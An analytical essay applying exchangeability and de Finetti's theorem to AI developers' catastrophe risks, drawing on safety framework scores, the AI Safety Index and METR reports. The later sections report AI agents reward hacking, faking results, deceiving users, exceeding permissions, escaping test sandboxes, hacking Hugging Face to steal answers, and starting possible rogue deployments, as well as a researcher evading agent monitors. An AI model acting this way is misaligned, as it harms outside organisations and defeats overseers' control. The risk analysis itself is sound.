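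### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that an endless series of yes-or-no cases is exchangeable if and only if its probabilities are a unique mixture of independent series with a common rate, as Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2023), in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*, state the result. For any particular pattern with *s* failures among *n* developers,

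P(pattern) = average of θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ

where θ is the unknown rate and the average runs over the analyst's beliefs about it. The analyst can therefore reason as if someone had picked a rate, kept it secret, and then let every developer fail or not fail independently at that rate.

According to Dawid, an analyst who judges the cases exchangeable must be certain that the frequency of failure would approach a fixed value in the long run. If they learned that value, they would have to use it as the probability for each case and regard the cases as independent. Until then, their probability for any one developer is the average of the rates they consider possible. With a lot of data, that average is close to the observed frequency, which Lindley and Novick then use as the probability for the next case.

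Independence holds only for someone who knows the rate. Dawid gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. A person might put the chance of heads at about 50% before any tosses, and might reasonably put it near 75% after seeing 75 heads in 100 tosses. If they had regarded the tosses as independent, those results could not have changed their estimate.

### A shared training method

In an invented example, several developers use the same training method, which has a 0.2 probability of being unsafe. If it is unsafe, each developer fails with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If it is safe, none fails. Each developer's risk is therefore 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

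The chance that two given developers both fail is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Once one developer has failed, the method is known to be unsafe, and the next developer's risk is 5% divided by 10%, or 50%. If the first developer does not fail during the period, the next one's risk is the chance that only the second fails (5%) divided by the chance that the first does not (90%), or about 5.6%. After five developers without a failure, it would be about 0.4%.

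In a large group of such developers, the frequency of failure would be either zero or about 50%. It would not be near 10%, which is the weighted average of the two possibilities. An insurer who covered a hundred of these companies and budgeted for ten failures would see either none or about fifty.

The same 10% can come from quite different beliefs. The table compares three sets of beliefs about ten developers, and the developers are interchangeable under each set. The last row might describe an analyst who knows that exactly one of the ten installed a corrupted component that will certainly cause a failure, but doesn't know which one.

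| Belief | Risk for each developer | Next developer's risk after one failure | Next developer's risk after one non-failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a known, independent risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A shared method may be unsafe | 10% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Exactly one of the ten will fail | 10% | 0% | 11.1% |

A regulator who knows only the figure of 10% per developer can't tell which row applies, so the figure doesn't help them decide how to react to the first accident.

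### Nuclear war and the passing years

People make a similar mistake when they extend a forecast over time. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of nuclear war next year at 1%. The forecaster doesn't know the true rate, so the 1% is an average over more and less dangerous possible worlds, and each year without war is some evidence that we live in a less dangerous one. Treating the 1% as a known rate ignores this evidence and gives a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of war within a century, which is too high.

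The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. A convenient way to represent uncertainty about the annual risk is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, which has an average of 1%. The chance of *T* years without war is then 99/(99 + *T*), so the chance of war within a century is about 50%. After 50 years without war, this forecaster would put the next year's risk at 1 in 150, while someone using the coin model would still say 1 in 100.

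The gap is larger at higher rates. If the average is 5% a year, the coin model gives a 0.6% chance of avoiding war for a century, while a similar spread of belief about the rate gives 16%. The earlier conversions between yearly and ten-year risks also assumed a known rate, so they need the same correction, as does the calculation of the chance that at least one of several developers fails.

Years also have to be interchangeable, and often they are not. A new arms race or a treaty would make the years after it unlike the years before. The risk from AI may depend mostly on when some new capability arrives. If so, years without a catastrophe before it arrives are weak evidence about the years after.

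### Why the theorem is only approximate for ten developers

De Finetti's theorem requires a series that could continue forever. Berta and colleagues give the standard example of a short series for which it does not hold. Exactly one of two cases will fail, and each is equally likely to be the one. The cases are exchangeable, but no mixture of shared failure rates θ fits them. Each case fails with probability 50%, so θ would have to average 50%. The chance that both fail would then be the average of θ², which is at least 25%, but the actual chance is zero.

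For a finite group, the exact picture is an urn with a fixed but unknown number of failures in it, from which the analyst draws without replacement. De Finetti's picture corresponds to putting each ball back. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), whose main tool is this comparison, limits how far apart the two can be. In the form that Berta and colleagues quote, if *k* cases come from an exchangeable group of *n*, the probability of any event involving them differs from that under the closest mixture of shared rates by at most

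k(k − 1) / 2n

For two developers out of ten, the error is at most 10 percentage points. For three it is at most 30 points, and for five the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. For two developers out of a thousand, the error is at most 0.1 points. The actual error may be much smaller, but *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) includes examples showing that, in general, the error can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than these limits as the group grows.

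An analyst can recover the exact theorem by treating today's ten developers as the start of a much longer list of companies that might have existed. This extra assumption rules out beliefs like the one about the corrupted component, in which one company's failure makes the others less likely to fail. The assumption is reasonable when the main worry is a shared flaw, but it would be a mistake if the developers were competing for something only one could get, such as a military contract that carried most of the risk.

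### Interchangeable to whom?

Developers can differ and still be interchangeable to someone who doesn't know which is which, like the students in Dawid's exam example. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they "differ widely". According to the blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), he was right that subject knowledge is important but "completely wrong" to think that exchangeable meant identical.

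Erik, a commenter on the post, regards exchangeability as a choice about which information to use. If he shows someone a clinical trial from a large medical database and tells them nothing else about it, the trial is exchangeable for them with every other trial in the database. If he adds that it is a phase 2 trial, it becomes exchangeable only with the other phase 2 trials.

An outsider can sometimes treat developers as interchangeable when an employee cannot, because the employee knows more about one of them. Suppose three of ten developers have switched off a monitoring system, and a developer's risk is 24% with the system off and 4% with it on. An outsider who knows this, but not which three they are, should estimate each developer's risk at 10%. An employee who also knows that one developer, Alder, has its system on should estimate Alder's risk at 4% and that of each of the other nine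 at about 10.7%. The employee can still treat those nine as interchangeable with one another, but not with Alder.

If Alder published the outsider's 10% as its own risk, it would be leaving out something it knows and would look more dangerous than it is. A company whose system was off would have a reason to prefer the group figure, because its own risk is 24% and the 10% would make it look safer.

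### Conditions to check

It is easier to look for reasons why the developers' labels might matter than to write down a joint probability for every pattern of failure.

The developers should have similar capabilities and safeguards, as far as the analyst knows. Otherwise the frequency depends on which developers are in the group. The invented frontier data covers 40 developer-years, with an incident frequency of 20%. Adding 60 developer-years from companies whose models are too weak to break into anything would lower that frequency to 8% without making Alder any safer. Differences in safeguards have the same effect, as the monitoring example shows.

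Developers should also have similar exposure to be treated as interchangeable. A developer-year doesn't account for how much a company's models are used during the year. One company may have a thousand customers running its models unsupervised, and another may have a hundred thousand. If each customer adds some risk, a single frequency per developer-year will be too low for the larger company and too high for the smaller one.

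The period matters because assuming exchangeability means ignoring the order of results. Another reader of the blog post, Christian, gives the example of two sequences of 24 results, each containing 12 ones. In the first, the ones are scattered among the zeros; in the second, they come in a single block followed by nine zeros. Someone who assumes exchangeability must make the same prediction after either sequence. But if the ones were failures, most people would suspect from the second sequence that somebody had fixed the problem. An analyst who pools developer-years from before and after such a fix will overestimate the present risk, and one who pools years of rising capability may underestimate it. Christian advises assuming exchangeability unless there is a specific reason not to, and dropping the assumption if the data contradict it, though he notes that dropping it breaks the strict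 Bayesian rules for updating beliefs.

No developer should enter or leave the group because of its outcome. Suppose 4 of 40 developers have an incident, so the true frequency is 10%. A researcher who builds a list from news coverage might include all four but only six of the other 36, and would find a frequency of 40%. If three of the four closed down after their incidents, a researcher who listed the surviving companies would find 1 in 37, or 2.7%. Being on either list is evidence about a developer's outcome, so a developer chosen without regard to outcome is not interchangeable with those on the list. The same problem arises when the developer being assessed is selected because of evidence about its outcome. If a regulator asks about Alder only because of rumours of an accident there, the frequency among all developers is too low a starting point.

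To treat developers as interchangeable, the analyst should know of no feature that separates some of them from the rest. Lindley and Novick connect this with the statistician Ronald Fisher's requirement that nobody be able to pick out a subgroup with a different frequency. They add that a single odd case can't change the long-run frequency of a large population but can violate exchangeability. Karl, the unusually bright student in Dawid's example, is such a case.

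Finally, one developer's conduct should not change another's risk. Suppose Alder and Birch each start with a 10% risk, but Alder releases its model first and Birch would halve its risk if it saw Alder fail. The chance that only Alder fails is 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%, but the chance that only Birch fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so the two are not interchangeable. Developers can remain interchangeable if they all influence one another equally, as in Dawid's urn, where each draw changes the next. But the frequency then depends on how the group's members affected one another, so the analyst has little reason to expect the same frequency in a larger group or a fiercer race.

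For AI developers, the judgement that these conditions hold must rest largely on faith. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, consider judgements of similarity more basic than judgements of probability, and they set out to clarify how far such judgements can rest on data and how far they must rest on "pure faith". Even in the invented data, the interval for developers that tested on isolated networks was too wide to show whether the practice made any difference, and for catastrophes there are no outcomes to compare.

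### Conditional interchangeability

When analysts do know of a difference between developers, they usually compare only those that are alike in that respect. Lindley and Novick define cases as exchangeable in an outcome *X*, given a feature *Y*, if swapping the labels of cases with the same value of *Y* leaves the joint probabilities of *X* unchanged. Developers with similar capabilities and safeguards might be interchangeable with each other even if developers across the whole industry are not.

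Suppose the shared-method example is extended so that five developers use method A and five use method B, and each method independently has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A failure at a developer using method A raises the risk for the other four to 50% and leaves the risk for those using B at 10%. Someone who doesn't know which developer uses which method has to average over the possibilities, so their estimate of any other developer's risk rises to 4/9 × 50% + 5/9 × 10%, or about 28%.

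The two methods may also have something in common. If method B has a 60% chance of being unsafe when A is unsafe, a failure at a company using A raises the risk for companies using B to 30%. This is less than the 50% for companies using A but more than the 10% for companies using B if the methods were unrelated.

A hierarchical model does the same with many features and partial similarities. It gives each developer its own rate, θᵢ, and treats the rates as related. A simple version is

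log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = α + β × capabilityᵢ − γ × safeguardsᵢ + uᵢ

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of failure. On the right, α sets the general level of risk, β and γ measure how much capability and safeguards change it, and uᵢ covers whatever else is different about developer *i*. The analyst treats only the uᵢ terms as interchangeable, usually as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ.

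The smaller τ is, the more we can learn about one developer from the others' records. Suppose the typical risk for companies with Alder's features is 10%. If τ is 0.5, about two-thirds of such companies have risks between 6% and 15%, so the others' records are a good guide to Alder's risk. If τ is 1.5, the range widens to between 2% and 33%, and those records are a poor guide. The fitted model moves each developer's estimate towards the value expected from its features, and moves it further when τ is small or the developer's own record is short.

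Such pooling has long seemed suspicious, because Charles Stein and Willard James proved around 1960 that it reduces the average squared error even for unrelated quantities. A comment under the blog post quotes the statistician Herbert Robbins's extreme example of a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. The post sensibly explains that unrelated quantities will probably be very different, so the estimated τ will be large and the model will pool them very little.

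### Which features to hold fixed

Choosing the features is harder than fitting the model. Lindley and Novick show this with invented results for 80 patients, half of whom receive a treatment. Half of the treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the others, so the treatment seems to help. But the recovery rate among men is 60% with the treatment and 70% without it, and among women it is 20% and 30%. The treatment looks good overall only because three-quarters of the treated patients are men, who recover more often anyway. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. If a new patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the expected recovery rate is 40% with the treatment and 50% without it, so Lindley and Novick would withhold the treatment.

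They then give the same numbers a different meaning. The treatment becomes a white variety of a plant and the alternative a black one, recovery becomes a high yield, and sex becomes height. The white variety yields more overall, but less among tall plants and less among short ones. The farmer should plant the white variety because it yields more partly by growing taller. Height is a result of the variety, whereas sex was settled before anyone chose a treatment. Since both examples use the same figures, we cannot tell from the data alone which comparison is right.

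A regulator studying whether outside audits make developers safer would face the same choice. If the most capable developers are the most likely to hire auditors, the regulator should compare developers of similar capability. But if audits work by persuading developers to restrict their releases, comparing only developers with equally restricted releases would hide the benefit.

Sometimes only part of the evidence carries over from one developer to another. Lindley and Novick consider a medical test and a new patient from a different city, where the disease may be more or less common but the test is equally reliable. Similarly, suppose a safety test flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. In a group where 20% of models are unsafe, a flagged model has a 67% chance of being unsafe. In a group where only 2% are unsafe, the chance is 14%. The developers are interchangeable in how reliably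 the test classifies their models, but an analyst who applied the 67% to the second group would also be assuming that unsafe models are equally common in both.

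## How alike are frontier developers in practice?

Frontier developers publish more about their safety policies than about their failures, so most comparisons between them are of documents, and these comparisons show large differences. There is less evidence on how their AI systems behave, and it is more mixed. Some test results differ greatly between companies, but similar failures appeared at several companies in 2026.

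### Safety frameworks

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

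The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. That is 20 points above Anthropic's score, so much of the best practice must be in other companies' frameworks. The frameworks therefore differ in content as well as in overall strength.

The frameworks also share weaknesses. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. If practice matches the documents, most of these companies could miss a danger that nobody had listed in advance.

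Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their documents say. They also assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a framework score doesn't measure risk. Anthropic's score is about four times Cohere's, but that doesn't make Cohere four times as dangerous, and a company with weaker models may have less to control. To convert scores into risks, an analyst would need to know how often companies with high and low scores have accidents, and twelve companies with a short history provide too little data to establish that.

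### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on more than their documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, results on safety benchmarks, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, using fixed standards but deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

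The table compares the results with those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out the previous December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
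| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 | |

The top three companies' scores barely changed, while xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half a point. The drops may reflect worse practices, but the institute had also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, the panel had a new member, and xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey. Because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed or whether a gap of 0.3 between two companies is meaningful.

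The scores depend partly on how much companies disclose. The five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and supplies evidence for others. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. It can't verify what companies claim, and it has too little public information to assess how much they invest in protecting their models from theft.

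Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral develops open models, which users can download and modify. Its objection has some merit for indicators about controls that only the operator of a closed service can apply, but less for whistleblower protection or a published safety policy, which any company could have.

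The gap between the leaders and the rest is much smaller on plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, for which Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. An analyst might reasonably give Anthropic and Mistral different estimates for the risk of an ordinary security failure, but would have less reason to do so for a risk that none of the nine has a convincing plan to control.

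### Incompatible thresholds

Anterola and colleagues found that three leading companies had no common danger threshold for cyberattacks, so the companies can't be compared by counting how many have crossed it.

A model crosses Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI instead bases its thresholds on what a model can do. Its "High" level includes models that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and its "Critical" level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version listed cyber as a danger but left the threshold undecided, and the new version dropped the category.

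The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, perhaps because few attackers would have access to it. If Anthropic had built that model, it would have crossed no cyber threshold. Yet the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. According to NDTV, Anthropic first released it only to a handful of trusted organisations because of these abilities. A count of threshold crossings would miss dangers that a company takes seriously but has no formal threshold for.

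Anterola and colleagues think some of these differences can be resolved. They judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum is feasible there, but that OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a minimum threshold that covers the wording of all three. Until the companies adopt common definitions, an analyst has to apply one definition to every company's models and ignore the companies' own announcements about which thresholds they have crossed.

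### The same tests for every company

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, applies the same tests to models from many developers, so differences in the developers' definitions don't affect the comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results, including those for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

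The order changed for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two Google models did best. Attackers compromised them within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A different Google model had done so badly on reward hacking, so part of the change may come from differences between Google's own models. Either way, an analyst can't assume that a company will rank the same on different hazards.

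The small percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many runs they are based on. The reward-hacking tests had 25 scenarios, and one failure in 25 would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs or some other averaging. If it came from, say, one failure in 125 independent runs, the 95% interval would be 0.02% to 4.4%, which includes the 4.1% for the Anthropic models. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% would still be far too large to be due to chance.

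These figures are good evidence that developers' models differ, but they measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, not how often a developer has a serious accident. A company could prevent accidents with a badly behaved model through strict monitoring, or might have them with a well-behaved model because it relied on the model too much.

### METR's finding about four companies

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own and whether they could cause a catastrophe. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the main example of a pooled finding, a conclusion about several companies taken together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than one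 model at its release. It then wrote a private report for each company and, in May 2026, published a report with conclusions about the industry.

METR concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) working inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not make such a deployment very robust. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

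Neither statement is about a named company. The conclusion that agents could start a rogue deployment might be true at all four companies or only at some. If it were true at exactly two, a reader who had no idea which two should give a 50% probability that it was true at any particular company. If it were true at only one, the probability would be 25%. A journalist who wrote that METR had found this danger at Meta would be treating the finding as true of all four.

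METR did not publish enough information to choose between these possibilities. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The report's lack of a ranking is therefore not evidence that the four companies were equally safe.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it stated that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. METR's published conclusions concern the industry, so this statement doesn't cover what matters for assessing a single company. If one company had switched off monitoring for half of its agents, for example, omitting that fact might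 not affect the conclusion that agents at these companies could start a small rogue deployment, but it would matter a great deal to someone assessing that company.

Any participant could also withdraw before approving the use of its confidential information, and readers would not know. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the remaining companies will look safer than the original group. For example, if 40% of companies had weak monitoring, and half of these withdrew along with a tenth of the others, 27% of the remaining companies would have weak monitoring, compared with 77% of those that withdrew. A reader who applied the figure for participants to a company outside the group could therefore be badly wrong.

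Some of the evidence also came from only one company. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, and could disable or fool it with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. These results apply to the other three developers only to the extent that their monitoring is similar, and METR found that the quality of monitoring varied.

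These compromises came with some independence for METR. The companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, whereas some earlier agreements required METR to submit reports for approval. The pooled finding is good evidence of what was possible at leading developers in early 2026, but a weak basis for ranking the four or estimating a probability for any one of them.

A report on a single company can have gaps too. METR later examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that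 "most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". Readers know which company the conclusions cover, but they can't check all the evidence.

### Common cause or coincidence?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had reached outside systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes one in which an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in the other, OpenAI's models found an unknown software flaw, used it to get out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI later said the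 incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

CBS News reported that Anthropic and Meta had similar problems. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also reported that agents trying to cheat on tasks had escaped from isolated test environments, and METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately went against their users' intentions. Those 44 include faked results as well as escapes, so they are not a count of attacks on outside organisations. Calculating a rate for each of the four companies would also require knowing how many tasks the agents had attempted and which company each incident belonged to.

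The number of companies that have incidents in the same year can't establish that the incidents share a cause, though it might suggest one. Suppose four developers each have an independent 20% risk of an incident in a year, the same frequency as in the invented data on frontier developers. The chance that at least three of them have one is 2.7%. If each had an 80% risk, the chance would be 82%. Incidents at three companies would therefore be strong evidence against independent risks of 20%. But the risks could have reached 80% because all four companies shared one flaw or because each had serious weaknesses of its own, and incidents at three companies would be equally likely in either case.

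To choose between them, investigators have to find out why each incident happened. Some cases look alike. For example, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out to cheat on tests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the task or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. One plausible common cause is that developers reward agents for successful results during training and sometimes reward cheating by accident. If so, other developers using similar training should expect similar behaviour, even if they have had no incident yet.

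The test environment is another possible cause. If two companies hired the same contractor to run their tests, one mistake in its network settings could let both companies' agents onto the internet. Changing contractors would then prevent further escapes at both companies, whereas a problem in training would remain after the change. If each company had made its own mistake in setting up its tests, the escapes would have no common technical cause, though the models' tendency to exploit such mistakes might still have one.

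METR wants independent researchers to investigate such questions. The Decoder explains that they would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They could also remove parts of the data to study their influence on the behaviour. If removing the same kind of data stopped the behaviour in two companies' models, that would be much better evidence of a common cause than both companies having incidents in the same year.

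### Who finds and reports incidents

An incident usually enters the public record only if someone notices it and then discloses it. The expected number of public incidents is roughly

actual incidents × share detected × share of those disclosed

In a hypothetical example, one company has 10 incidents, detects 80% of them and publishes all of those, so the public hears of 8. A second company has 20 incidents, detects 20% of them and publishes half of those, so the public hears of 2. Judging by the published incidents, the first company appears to have four times as many as the second, when it actually has half as many.

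Detection can be slow even at a leading developer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face case to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An attack on a smaller organisation with less skilled staff might have stayed unexplained.

Disclosure is largely up to the companies. OpenAI appears to have disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer. With such delays, incidents may look clustered in time only because companies announced them together. One company's disclosure may also prompt others to search their records. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but they send these reports privately to a state office. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks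 even the Hugging Face attack would not have been reportable under SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

This makes it hard to use incidents to test whether the AI Safety Index predicts risk. The Index gives credit for openness, and open companies are likely to disclose more incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores and have also disclosed incidents. A reader might wrongly conclude that good safety practices cause accidents, or that a company that discloses little is safe because it has published no incidents.

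### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have also looked for shared weaknesses by comparing models' wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measures how often they gave the same wrong answer. This prevents two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right. The models' errors were correlated, more strongly for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. The researchers suggest that models' mistakes are converging as the models improve. They also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two good models might choose the same one without sharing a flaw.

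*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Across 568 questions, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after the researchers removed those whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The researchers cite a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

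With a correlation this high, a second or third opinion adds little. If *n* forecasters have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of a single forecaster's error variance:

(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Three independent forecasters would cut the variance by two-thirds. With a correlation of 0.77, three models cut it by only 15%.

The correlation may exaggerate how similarly the models reason. If an error is the difference between a forecast and what happened, forecasters' errors are partly correlated because they face the same outcomes. Three people who separately answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The lower correlations for people suggest that shared outcomes don't fully explain the models' correlation, but the figures for people come from earlier research and may not be directly comparable.

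Shared wrong answers are also only indirect evidence about accidents. GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of 2026, and a shared mistake about a forecast doesn't mean two models would both break out of a test. Monitoring is the most direct link between shared errors and accidents. If a company uses one AI model to check another, the monitor may miss mistakes it would make itself. A monitor from a different developer should help, but by less than it would if the two models' errors were independent.

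Using 0.77 as the correlation between developers' accidents would therefore be a mistake. If two developers each have a 10% risk of an accident, the chance that both have one is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their accidents. In the earlier example of a shared training method, this chance was 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. At 0.77 the chance would be 7.9%, and an accident at one developer would raise the other's risk from 10% to 79%. Correlated answers alone can't justify such a large increase, because security, monitoring and luck also affect whether a model's mistake leads to an accident.

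### Which conditions for interchangeability hold?

The nine companies in the AI Safety Index differ too much in capabilities and safeguards to be interchangeable. The Future of Life Institute chose them partly to represent different regions, and it kept DeepSeek even though the company had no model among the ten most capable at the time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are more alike. An analyst could provisionally group these three for a broad question, such as whether a company will have a serious incident next year, but not for the narrower question of how often their models cheat.

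Frontier developers' AI agents are unlikely to have similar opportunities to cause harm, and it is hard to check whether they do. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal code with AI grew a hundredfold in six months, and that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which company's agents have more opportunities to cause harm. If companies published the number of hours their agents work with access to outside systems, that would be a better denominator than developer-years.

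The hundredfold increase also means that OpenAI's situation was quite different at the start and end of the same six months, so the condition of a stable period is not met. METR estimated in Scripps News that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In May 2026, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its finding from February and March may therefore understate what later agents could do, unless safeguards improved as quickly.

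Lists of published incidents fail the condition that no company should enter or leave the group because of its outcome. METR's group of four participants may also fail it, because a company could leave without public notice. Tests like Gray Swan's do better if the tester chooses which models to include before seeing the results.

The developers also differ in known ways. Anyone who knows the names of METR's four participants can look up each one's test results, policies and past incidents, and would have to ignore that information to treat the four as interchangeable.

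Finally, the developers influence one another. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when approaching danger limits, some citing what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the group. Their accident frequency could be different if the developers agreed to slow down together.

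## How does a figure for the world translate into one developer's risk?

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere in the world at 10%, and there are five frontier developers. Dividing by five seems to give each developer a risk of 2%. Whether that is right depends on what a developer's "risk" means, and people use the word for at least three quantities:

- the probability that this developer's AI causes a catastrophe (its own risk);
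- its share of the blame if a catastrophe occurs;
- the fall in the world's risk if the developer were absent, which is its marginal risk measured against a world containing only the others.

A figure for the world can be very different from one developer's risk. If two factories on a lake each release enough poison to kill every fish, each factory's own risk of killing the fish is 100%, the two share the blame, and closing one would save no fish.

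### What a world figure of 10% allows

We assume for now that only these five developers can cause a catastrophe, that they are equally risky, and that the other four would behave the same way if one were absent. The world's risk, *W*, is the probability that at least one developer causes a catastrophe. It can't be lower than one developer's risk, *p*, or higher than the sum of all five, 5*p*. So *p* must be between *W*/5 and *W*, which is 2% to 10%.

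A developer's absence prevents a catastrophe only if no other developer would have caused one. Two developers can't both be the only one to fail, so the five probabilities of being the only one add up to at most *W*, and each is at most *W*/5. For *n* equal developers,

marginal risk ≤ *W*/*n* ≤ own risk ≤ *W*

Simple division therefore gives the minimum for a developer's own risk and the maximum for its marginal risk. The table shows both risks when the world's risk is 10%.

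| How the five developers' failures are related | Own risk of each | Fall in world risk if one were absent |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 2% | 2 points |
| They are independent | 2.1% | 1.9 points |
| A shared method may be unsafe, and each developer then fails half the time | 5.2% | 0.3 points |
| One common cause makes all five fail | 10% | None |

In the independent case, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.1, so *p* is 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or 2.1%. With only the other four developers, the world's risk would be 1 − 0.9^(4/5), or 8.1%. The third row uses the earlier example of a shared training method, but lowers the chance that the method is unsafe from 20% to 10.3% so that the world figure is 10%.

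Human extinction can happen only once, but it does not fully fit the first row. If the five developers pose equal, steady and independent dangers, each has a 2% chance of being the one that causes it. But removing one developer would lower the world's risk by 1.9 percentage points, because another might cause extinction later in the period instead.

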